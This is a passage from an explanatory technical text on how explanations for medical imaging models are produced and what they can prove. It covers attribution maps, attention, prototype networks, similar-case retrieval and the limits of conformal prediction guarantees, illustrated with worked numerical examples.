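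Integrated gradients deal with the flat region by starting from a baseline image *x′* that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black one. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's film, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the amount the pixel changed:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

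In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The attributions of all pixels always sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness. If the black image scores 0.02 and the patient's film 0.82, the attributions sum to exactly 0.80. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of it. Developers can check the approximation by adding up the attributions, though a correct total does not show that each pixel's attribution is right.

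They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In the image they show, the attributions fall on a few visible lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They infer that the network responds to lesion boundaries.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input. Among methods that follow a single path, it is provably the only one that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they do not make integrated gradients the only reasonable choice.

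### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, works on the network's internal grid instead of its pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, the filter-based kind to which the pneumonia network belongs. The grid of numbers from one filter in the last convolutional layer is called a channel, *A^k*. Grad-CAM gives every channel one weight, the average gradient of the raw score *y* over the *Z* positions of the grid:

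$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where they respond with 2 and 1 gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A position with responses of 0.2 and 3 gets −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The map therefore shows only evidence for the chosen diagnosis, and a region that counted against pneumonia looks the same as one that made no difference.

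Each position in the pneumonia network's 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or about 5 cm by 5 cm on a film 35 cm wide. Earlier layers have finer grids but detect simpler patterns. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between complex patterns and spatial detail, and found that maps from earlier layers separated the classes less well. Software enlarges the 49 values to cover the film and blends between neighbours. This blending produces the rounded outline of a red patch, so the outline does not show where a lesion ends.

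Some networks compute the score by averaging each channel over the grid, multiplying the averages by fixed weights and adding a constant *b*. In these networks, the Grad-CAM weights equal the network's own weights up to a constant factor, and the map before the ReLU divides the score, minus *b*, exactly among the positions. In other networks, the Grad-CAM weights are an approximation that holds only for images close to the current film.

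### Hiding parts of the input

Occlusion covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the probability falls. It needs no access to the network's internals and directly measures the effect of changing the input. However, each patch requires another run. Singh and colleagues report that covering pixels one at a time can take several hours per image, so researchers usually cover patches of 5 by 5 pixels or more. A variant called RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was visible.

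Occlusion results are hard to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose a model for patient records outputs a risk of 0.1 for a patient with neither fever nor low blood oxygen, 0.3 for fever alone, 0.2 for low oxygen alone and 0.8 for both. For a patient with both, removing the fever lowers the risk by 0.6 and removing the low oxygen lowers it by 0.5. These add up to 1.1, although the patient's risk is only 0.7 above that of someone with neither, because occlusion counts the joint effect twice. Occlusion can also miss an effect. If pneumonia in either lung is enough for a high score and a patient has it in both, covering one lung at a time changes the score very little.

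Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) hides many combinations of inputs and fits a simple formula to the results. For an image, the software first groups neighbouring pixels into superpixels. It then fits

$$F \approx b_0 + \sum_j b_j z_j$$

where *z_j* is 1 if superpixel *j* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and reports the weights *b_j* as the attributions. The risk model has only four combinations. If all four count equally, the best fit gives 0.4 to fever and 0.3 to low oxygen, and it predicts a risk of 0.7 for the patient instead of 0.8, because a linear formula has no term for the two together. But LIME gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. If the version with both features removed counts for almost nothing, the fit moves to 0.6 and 0.5, the same as occlusion. A setting that no clinician sees decides between these answers.

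SHapley Additive exPlanations (SHAP) use a rule from game theory for sharing a gain among players. The features enter the model one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it enters. Since the credit depends on the order, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For the patient with both features there are two:

| Order | Credit to fever (A) | Credit to low oxygen (B) |
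|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Low oxygen first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The Shapley values, 0.4 for fever and 0.3 for low oxygen, sum to 0.7, the rise in predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.8. Fever alone adds 0.2 and low oxygen alone adds 0.1. The remaining 0.4 arises only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them. A bar chart of the two values doesn't show this, so a clinician might conclude that the model's output would fall by 0.4 without the fever, when it would fall by 0.6. Neither value predicts what treating the fever would do for the patient, because the model learned associations, not causal effects.

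With *n* features there are *n*! orders in which to add them, so software has to sample or approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and that even one order takes 10,000 passes. They also show that Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree when both are computed correctly. Their example is a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, whereas the Shapley rule gives half to each. They call preferring one result "somewhat subjective".

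*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that when attribution maps for a patient conflict, clinicians should not pick the one that fits their intuition. It advises them to consult validation data and raise the discrepancy with the vendor.

### Choices that the user never sees

The risk model's starting point of 0.1 comes from choosing to compare the patient with someone who has neither fever nor low oxygen. A hospital might instead compare the patient with a typical patient on its respiratory ward, who has low oxygen but no fever and whose risk is 0.2. Fever then accounts for the whole 0.6 difference in risk, and low oxygen for none of it, because both patients have low oxygen. SHAP software often averages over a group of reference patients, which gives a third set of attributions.

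| Patient compared with | Starting risk | Fever | Low oxygen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Someone with low oxygen only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| An equal mix of the two | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Every row uses the same patient and model, and each is correct for its own comparison. If a screen shows the bars without the reference group, the viewer can't tell which comparison they explain.

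The choice of baseline also matters for images. In integrated gradients, each pixel's attribution includes the factor *x_i* − *x′_i*, so with a black baseline every fully black pixel gets zero, even if the network relies on it. This can hide evidence of a collapsed lung, which often appears on an X-ray as a dark band of air beside the lung. A white baseline allows black pixels to receive nonzero attributions, but pure white pixels then get zero.

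Occlusion, LIME and SHAP must replace the parts of the input they hide. A grey square on a chest film resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image looks strange, not because a finding has gone. Blurring the area or painting in healthy tissue looks more natural, but painting in tissue requires another model. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compared the effect of covering the area that radiologists had marked with that of covering a random area of the same size. For one chest X-ray model, the difference in effect on the answer was 0.568 with grey and 0.692 with blur. Both fills led to the same conclusion for that model, although the difference changed by about a fifth.

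Software commonly rescales each map before colouring it, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Every map then has a red spot, even if all its original values were tiny, so redness cannot be compared between patients' films. In the convention Singh and colleagues describe, red marks evidence for the diagnosis and blue marks evidence against it, but on many Grad-CAM overlays blue means only a low value.

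Some systems draw a box around all areas of the image that score above a cut-off. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, measured how much such boxes overlapped with areas they had verified as driving the model's answer. Tuning the cut-off raised the average overlap for integrated gradients from 13% to 26% without changing the attribution maps.

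### Why attention looks like an explanation

Vision transformers have a component that seems to make these calculations unnecessary. They represent each patch of the film, often 16 by 16 pixels, by a list of numbers called a token. Many also have a class token, from which the network computes its final answer. In every layer, several attention heads update each token with a weighted average of information from all the others:

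$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here *q* comes from the token being updated, *k_j* and *v_j* come from token *j*, *d* is the length of *q*, and the attention weights *a_j* sum to 1. The class token's weights form a grid over the film. The network already computes and uses these weights, so it is natural to display them as "where the model looked".

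An attention weight measures how much of one token's information a head mixes into another in one layer, not how much that information changes the answer. Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to a patch whose *v* would add 0.1 to the pneumonia score, and 0.3 to a patch whose *v* would add 2. The first patch contributes 0.07 and the second 0.6, but the map is brighter over the first. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a diagnosis. In later layers each token contains information from the whole film, so its position on the grid no longer indicates where that information came from.

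Attention rollout tries to trace the information back through the layers. It averages the heads in layer *ℓ* into a table *A_ℓ* of weights between all tokens and multiplies the layers together:

$$R_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)\,R_{\ell-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

The identity matrix *I* stands for the information each token carries forward unchanged, and the class token's row of the final table becomes the heatmap. The equal split between old and new information is an assumption, and rollout still leaves out the *v_j*. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes the approach as empirically motivated but not theoretically justified. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout follows the transformer's routing more closely than gradient methods do, but acknowledges that the map does not depend on the predicted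 class. A film showing both pneumonia and fluid would get the same map for both diagnoses. To fix this, newer variants weight the attention by the gradient of a chosen class.

### Current practice with transformers

Medical papers still present attention maps as explanations. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) uses rollout and cites attention concentrated on tumour masses as a sign of clinical coherence. This suggests that the maps are plausible, but an unfaithful map can also be plausible. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared gradient-weighted rollout with Grad-CAM on blood cell and breast ultrasound images, and found that the Grad-CAM maps were more precise and the rollout maps more scattered.

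Grad-CAM is harder to apply to a transformer because it has no convolutional channels. Developers have to choose a layer, one of several sets of numbers within it, and the tokens whose gradients supply the weights. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) count well over 100 plausible combinations for one standard transformer. On a photograph of a terrier, some of the resulting maps highlighted the dog, while others looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank because only the class token reaches the classifier, so the patch tokens in that layer have no gradient.

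They also read 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. About 58% cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and about 15% justified the adaptation or cited work that had explicitly adapted a method for transformers. Readers therefore often can't tell from the label "Grad-CAM" how a heatmap was made, and authors can choose the most convincing version without meaning to mislead.

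Results on older networks are a poor guide to choosing an attribution method for a newer one. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ranked attribution methods on eight networks by how often the brightest point of the attribution map fell on the object in a photograph. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every network.

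For vision-language models, developers must also choose whether the map explains one word, the probability of "yes", or the whole answer. *MEDIC-AD* (2026) describes how recent models display cross-attention, the weights between words and image patches, as heatmaps. Wall and colleagues found that in one such model the map changed substantially depending on the word and the layer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether attention in medical vision-language models matches what drives the answer. They hid 256 patches of each chest film one at a time and compared the change in the answer with the attention on each patch. For three versions of the model MedGemma-4B, the correlation ran from −0.17 to −0.05, and on a second dataset it was about +0.06. With correlations this close to zero, attention is almost no guide to which patches matter. However, hiding one small patch at a time may miss a finding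 that spreads over many of them. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of +0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its heatmap showed attention to an image it barely used.

Xiong and colleagues return to occlusion, with regions that clinicians can name. Their method, MedFocus, locates 11 anatomical regions such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and blacks out a box around each in turn. For region *c* it adds up how much less probable each token *y_t* of the original answer becomes:

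$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid \text{film}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{film without } c)\bigr)$$

Each probability also depends on the question and the tokens before *y_t*. MedFocus reports the region, or preset group of regions, with the largest Δ, and marks the whole image if no removal lowers the answer's probability by more than a quarter. The result is easier to question than a heatmap because a radiologist can dispute a named region such as "left lung". But the list contains only anatomical regions, so if the model relied on a hospital marker in the corner, MedFocus could at best mark the whole image. If the marker lay inside one of the boxes, MedFocus could attribute the answer to the anatomy in that box instead.

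## How prototypes and similar cases are produced

A heatmap marks where the evidence lies but not how the network interpreted it. Showing a patch of another patient's film beside it seems to fill this gap, because it suggests that the network treated the two areas alike. In a prototype network, the comparison produces the probability, so different examples would give a different probability. Cases retrieved after the prediction don't affect it, so deleting the archive would leave the prediction at 0.82.

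In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototype network that many medical versions adapt. They note that one can find the images that most strongly activate an ordinary trained network's filters, but that the network does not use those images in its computation, so explanations built from them are not always faithful.

### ProtoPNet step by step

Their network, ProtoPNet, begins like the pneumonia network, with layers that reduce the image to a 7 by 7 grid with a list of numbers *z* at each position. A prototype *p_j* is a list of the same length, so the software can compare it with every position. It computes the squared distance between the two lists, converts this into a similarity, and keeps the highest similarity anywhere on the grid:

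$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero when the match is exact. Each class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, and a last step converts the class scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Suppose a network has to decide between pneumonia and fluid around the lung. It has one prototype for each, (0.9, 0.2) for pneumonia and (0.2, 0.8) for fluid, and a grid of only four positions. With *ε* = 0.0001, one film gives these values:

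| Position | Features | Squared distance to pneumonia | Similarity | Squared distance to fluid | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.10 | **2.40** |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.02 | **3.93** | 0.61 | 0.97 |

If each class's score uses only that class's prototype, with a weight of 1, the scores are 3.93 and 2.40. The probability of pneumonia is e^3.93 / (e^3.93 + e^2.40), or 0.82. The screen can show a box around position 4 next to the pneumonia prototype, and a clinician could redo the sum by hand.

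The clinician can't check why position 4 has the features 0.8 and 0.3. Gallée et al. (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, criticize ProtoPNet for identifying a region and a matching prototype without clarifying why the two count as similar. The match could rest on texture, brightness or the shape of a rib.

The design also suits birds, which Chen and colleagues tested it on, better than it suits healthy lungs. A bird belongs to one species, but a film with pneumonia in one lung may show a healthy lung on the other side. A "no pneumonia" prototype that depicts healthy lung would closely match that side.

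### Training and the projection step

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the filters and the prototypes together to reduce

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

Cross-entropy is the usual training penalty. For each training image, the cluster cost, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its own class, then averages these distances over all images. The separation cost, Sep, is minus the corresponding average for prototypes of other classes. Reducing Clst pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class, and reducing Sep pushes it away from prototypes of other classes.

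After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. The prototype then corresponds to a specific patch of one patient's film, which the software can display.

Projection can change predictions. If the nearest real patch to the pneumonia prototype has the features (0.95, 0.15), its squared distance to position 4 is 0.045 instead of 0.02. The similarity falls from 3.93 to 3.14, and the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.82 to 0.68. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection leaves correct predictions unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the margin between the top two classes is wide enough.

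The third stage adjusts only the final weights. In the first stage, these are fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, which would have given the example film a probability of 0.91. In the third stage, a penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the explanation relies less on reasoning such as "this is pneumonia because it does not look like fluid".

To draw a prototype, the software enlarges the similarity map of the prototype's source image and puts a box around the top 5% of pixels. The enlargement and cut-off determine the edges of the box, and the features inside may also depend on pixels outside it.

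On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet with a 121-layer base network identified 80.2% of birds correctly, compared with 80.5% for the same network without prototypes. Across the six base networks tested, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points.

### Signs of different sizes

An enlarged heart fills much of a chest film, while a nodule may occupy a few millimetres. A prototype of fixed size will be too small for one or too large for the other. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *XProtoNet*, therefore let the network predict an area for each prototype. This occurrence map gives every grid position *u* a weight *M_u* between 0 and 1, and the network pools the features *F_u* accordingly:

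$$f = \sum_u M_u F_u, \qquad s = \frac{f\cdot p}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

The similarity *s* runs from −1 to 1. Each disease has three prototypes, and its probability depends only on these, so the model doesn't need a prototype for health. Two additional penalties keep the area small and make it scale with the image.

In a version with fixed patches, the prototype for an enlarged heart showed only part of the heart, and its similarity to a film from a patient without the condition was 0.775. XProtoNet's prototype covered almost the whole heart, and its similarity to the same film was negative. Across 14 diseases, the mean AUROC rose from 0.792 with the best patch size to 0.820 with XProtoNet. Almost half of this gain came from hernia, which rose from 0.714 to 0.896. The other diseases improved by 0.007 to 0.033.

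XProtoNet condenses a whole area into one list of features before comparing it, so when the area is as large as the heart, the clinician can't tell which part produced the match. Developers can control where prototypes come from. When Kim and colleagues restricted them to areas inside the boxes supplied with some films in the dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.850, against 0.849 without the restriction.

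The survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists other variants, including rectangular prototypes for COVID-19 and a mammography network that learns features of mass margins.

### Grades and ages

Some predictions are positions on a scale. Diabetic eye disease, for example, has grades from 0 to 4, and a network that treats them as unrelated classes ignores that 3 is closer to 4 than to 0. Hesse and Namburete (2022), in *INSightR-Net*, give each prototype a number *l_j* on the scale and predict a weighted mean:

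$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j s_j r_j l_j}{\sum_j s_j r_j}$$

Here *s_j* is the similarity and *r_j* is a learned importance. If three equally important prototypes with grades 3, 2 and 0 have similarities of 8, 4 and 1, the predicted grade is 32/13, or about 2.5.

INSightR-Net had the same mean error as an ordinary network, 0.59 of a grade. But it uses 50 prototypes, and on average about 15 of them were needed to account for 80% of the weight in a prediction. In the example that Hesse and Namburete print, the top three account for 33%. A screen showing only those three would show real parts of the computation but leave out two-thirds of the weight. The researchers also spaced the prototypes' labels evenly from −0.9 to 4.9 before training and kept them fixed during projection, so a reader could easily mistake the number beside a prototype for the grade given to that patient's eye.

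*Prototype Learning for Explainable Brain Age Prediction* (2023) extends the method to age prediction, using prototypes that represent whole brain scans. According to *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), researchers have used the method to estimate brain age from MRI and gestational age from fetal ultrasound, averaging only the prototypes within a fixed distance of the new scan.

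### Prototypes for named attributes

Proto-Caps matches a lung nodule to a separate prototype for each of eight attributes, such as roundness, sharpness of the margin and spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge), so that clinicians can see what each match means. Up to four radiologists scored each nodule for these attributes. For each attribute, the network computes a list of 16 numbers and finds the prototype whose list is closest. That prototype's score becomes the predicted attribute score, and the lists of all eight matched prototypes together determine the predicted malignancy. A clinician who sees a smooth nodule matched to a spiky one under "spiculation" has a specific reason to doubt the result.

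The predicted malignancy was within one point of the radiologists' rating on a five-point scale for 93.1% of samples. This criterion is generous, and the ratings are radiologists' opinions rather than biopsy results. Accuracy was still 92.3% when only 1% of the training samples had attribute scores, so annotation may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

Gallée et al. tested two versions of projection. One replaces each prototype with the features of a real nodule, as ProtoPNet does. The other, which they recommend, saves an image of the nearest real nodule but leaves the prototype's learned numbers unchanged. With 16 numbers per attribute, the two were about equally accurate. In the recommended version, however, the network compares a new nodule with numbers that don't belong to any patient, and the displayed nodule is only the closest real match. The explanation therefore depends partly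 on the kind of after-the-fact search that prototype networks were meant to avoid. How much this matters depends on how far the learned numbers are from the displayed nodule's features, and the software could display that distance.

### Learning prototypes before the diagnoses

The methods above learn prototypes for a fixed set of labels, so adding a diagnosis requires new training. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns prototypes without diagnoses, from electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The network scores each ECG's similarity to 1,000 prototypes. It trains on pairs of ECGs from the same patient, learning prototypes that make the scores more alike for two recordings from one patient than for recordings from different patients.

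Labels come in afterwards. For every prototype *k* and diagnosis *l*, the software compares the prototype's average similarity *ā* on ECGs with and without the diagnosis, relative to the variance *v* in each group:

$$Q_{k,l} = \frac{\bar a^{+}_{k,l}-\bar a^{-}_{k,l}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(v^{+}_{k,l}+v^{-}_{k,l})}}$$

An optimisation step then assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis to maximise the total of these scores, and no prototype is used twice. Projection links each prototype to a real ECG with that diagnosis, and the prediction is computed from a weighted sum of similarities to the prototypes. When labelled data were scarce, with as few as 256 labelled ECGs, this procedure outperformed prototype networks trained directly on the diagnoses.

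### Prototypes with a spread

A fixed prototype gives a single distance, which doesn't show how much the explanation would change with another equally good prototype. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) replaces the prototypes of each class with a probability distribution. The software, Prob-PSENN, draws many sets of prototypes and makes a prediction from each. It then uses the entropy formulas for ensembles to split the total uncertainty into noise and disagreement between the predictions. However, the layers that compute the features stay fixed, so a shortcut in those layers affects every draw.

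The distances also indicate why a case is uncertain. An image about equally far from the prototypes of two classes is ambiguous, while one far from all prototypes is unfamiliar, and even its best match explains little. Vadillo and colleagues measure unfamiliarity as the share of training images of the predicted class that lie at least as close to that class's prototypes as the new image does. Discarding images that scored above 0.99 raised accuracy on small pictures of clothing from 92.0% to 95.6%. If new images resembled the training images, about 1% should score above 0.99, but 9% did. The network probably places training images closer to the prototypes than new ones, which is a reason to set such thresholds on held-out cases.

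Vadillo and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, clothing, Japanese characters and house numbers, not on medical data. A decoder generates their prototypes from the sampled numbers, so a clinician would see a synthetic image with no corresponding patient, follow-up or confirmed diagnosis.

### Retrieving similar cases

Retrieval works with any trained network. As in distance-based uncertainty estimates, the software stores the internal features *h* of old films and finds the few films whose features are nearest to those of the new one. It then displays those films with their recorded diagnoses. If the software also used the majority diagnosis among those films as its prediction, the films would become part of the computation of that prediction.

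Which films count as similar depends on the features. Suppose one feature measures density in the lung and another responds to the appearance of films from portable machines. The new film has the values 0.8 and 0.9. Archive film A shows pneumonia and comes from a fixed machine (0.8, 0.2), while B shows clear lungs and comes from a portable one (0.3, 0.9). B is closer, at a distance of 0.5 against 0.7, so the clinician sees a healthy patient's film that came from the same kind of machine.

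The network may not have used the second feature. If that feature's weight in the last step is zero, it cannot affect the probability, but it still counts fully in the distance. Developers can multiply each feature by its weight before they measure distances, which in this case makes A an exact match. They can also take the features from a different network, but then the neighbours give no information about how the original network reached 0.82. The screen shows none of these choices. A search for five neighbours also always returns five, and clinicians cannot see how far away they are unless the display includes the distances.

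Training affects similarity in prototype networks too. Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to judge ECG prototypes. The students rated 91% of the prototypes learned without diagnoses as good examples, compared with 66% of those learned from diagnoses, although the network trained on diagnoses was more accurate.

### Influence functions

Developers can also ask which training cases shaped a prediction, whether or not they look like the new film. The direct test is to remove one training film, train again and see how far the 0.82 moves. Nobody can afford to do this for 100,000 films, so influence functions estimate the change from gradients:

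$$\Delta F(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is the removed film, *L* its training penalty, *n* the number of training films and *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalty. All derivatives are with respect to the network's weights. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that removing one film shifts the weights only slightly. Deep networks meet these assumptions only roughly, and *H* is so large that software has to approximate it.

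The films that most influence a prediction can differ from those that look most like the new film. An archive film that looks almost identical to the new one may have hardly any influence, because the network already classifies it with near certainty and its gradient is close to zero. A mislabelled film may have a great deal of influence. Influence functions are therefore more useful to a developer looking for labelling errors than to a clinician who wants a comparable patient.

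## What can be proved about the three outputs

A theorem holds at every hospital that meets its assumptions, including hospitals where nobody has collected test data. But the clinician's screen rarely shows those assumptions or the exact quantity the theorem describes. Conformal prediction has the best guarantee of the methods described so far, but that guarantee is easy to mistake for a stronger one.

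### Coverage on average

The rank argument for conformal lists limits the chance of missing the true diagnosis to *α*, provided the new patient and the calibration patients are exchangeable. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the result in a form equivalent to

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

where *X* is the new film, *Y* the true diagnosis and *C*(*X*) the list.

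This average can hide large differences between groups of patients. If coverage is 95% for nine tenths of patients and 45% for the remaining tenth, the average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The tenth with low coverage may be the patients with the most serious disease. At the Indiana hospitals, where 1.0% of films carried a pneumonia label, a system that listed only "no pneumonia" for every patient would have 99% coverage and miss every patient with pneumonia.

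The exchangeability requirement also restricts where the theorem applies. If a hospital in Indiana uses software calibrated at Mount Sinai, the new patients come from a different source and the theorem no longer applies. A clinician can conclude only that, over many patients from the same source as the calibration patients, about nine lists in ten should contain the true diagnosis.

### Coverage for one patient

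A clinician would prefer a list with a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis for the patient in the room. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Suppose a method did guarantee 90% coverage for essentially every film, whatever the true relation between films and diseases. If no exact film ever occurs twice, which is nearly true of X-rays, each possible diagnosis would have to appear on the list with a probability of at least 90%. With four possible diagnoses, the average list would contain at least 3.6 of them.

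The reason is that data cannot rule out an unexpected diagnosis for one particular film. Suppose the method usually leaves fluid around the lung off its list for a certain film. Now imagine a second hospital that is identical except that all patients whose films are almost indistinguishable from this one have fluid. If such films are rare enough, the two hospitals' datasets will almost certainly look the same, so the method will usually leave fluid off the list at the second hospital too, even though fluid is the correct diagnosis there. To meet its guarantee at both hospitals, the method has to list fluid, and the same is true of every other diagnosis.

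*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a weaker guarantee would help. Its example is a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage on average could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. To prevent this, one could require 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. Ranges with 99.5% coverage overall would meet this requirement, because even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the patients, only 5% of that tenth would get a wrong range. But such ranges are usually very wide, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better. Its theorem is about numerical predictions such as blood pressure, whereas Vovk's also covers diagnoses.

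The demand is too strong because it includes every conceivable subgroup. If developers name the groups in advance, they can calibrate within each one, and the rank argument then applies to each group. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest range that any of the patient's groups requires. Vovk also calibrates separately for each diagnosis. At a 90% target, at least 90% of pneumonia patients would then get a list that includes pneumonia. The Indiana system above would fail to provide this guarantee. The guarantee still holds if pneumonia becomes more or less common, provided that films with and without it look the same as before. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) counts guarantees for groups and for diagnoses among the partial ways around the impossibility result.

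Developers can also assume that similar films have similar probabilities of disease. Coverage can then approach the target for each patient as the dataset grows, but nobody can verify the assumption for rare presentations. For an individual patient, a clinician can therefore rely on the 90% only as a figure for the groups within which the developers calibrated, and may want to ask which groups those were.

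### How many cases a guarantee needs

Vovk's inequality also averages over calibration sets. A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same threshold for years, so it needs to know how bad an unlucky calibration can be.

With 19 calibration cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. For each calibration case, take the share of all future patients with a lower score. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, these shares are 19 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true coverage *c* is the 18th smallest of them. Its distribution is called Beta(18, 2), with density

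$$f(c) = 342\,c^{17}(1-c)$$

The mean is 18/20, the promised 90%. Coverage falls below 80% exactly when at least 18 of the 19 numbers are below 0.8:

$$P(c<0.8) = 0.8^{19} + 19 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{18} \approx 0.083$$

About one hospital in twelve would therefore calibrate correctly, report a 90% guarantee and give its patients less than 80%. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Chance that coverage is below 80% |
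|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest | 20% | 11% |
| 19 | 18th | 20% | 8% |
| 50 | 46th | 11% | 2% |
| 200 | 181st | 1.5% | under 0.01% |

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, checked this on microscope images of colon tissue. They trained a network to recognise nine types of tissue and calibrated it many times on small sets of new images. With ten images per set, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage, close to the 20% in the table. The shortfall disappeared only with sets of 200 images.

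Kladny and colleagues object to how developers use the theory, not to the mathematics. Developers often say the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but that is true only of coverage averaged over many fresh sets. Kladny and colleagues consider the guarantee for a single calibration useful only when the set is very large. That seems a little harsh, since Vovk's remedy is to aim for higher coverage. With 200 cases, a hospital that uses the 188th smallest score instead of the 181st can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 90%. This makes the lists longer, because average coverage rises to about 93.5%.

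Similar arithmetic applies to any claim of a low error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a model is wrong on fewer than 1% of cases, a developer needs 299 independent cases with no errors. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If the model makes one error, the requirement rises to 473 cases. The Indiana test set had 39 films with pneumonia. A model that caught all 39 could still miss up to 7.4% of such patients at the same level of confidence.

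Vovk points out that the conformal guarantee for a single calibration is very similar to the ordinary test-set bound, and that neither applies to the individual patient. A clinician who sees "90% guaranteed" should treat it like a result from a test set, and ask how many calibration cases there were and where they came from.

### Penalties that reward false certainty

The main theorems about epistemic uncertainty concern networks that learn to output it. The evidential networks of Sensoy and colleagues output a distribution over possible probabilities of pneumonia, which should be wide when the network has seen few similar films. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that training with the usual penalties does not make a network behave this way.

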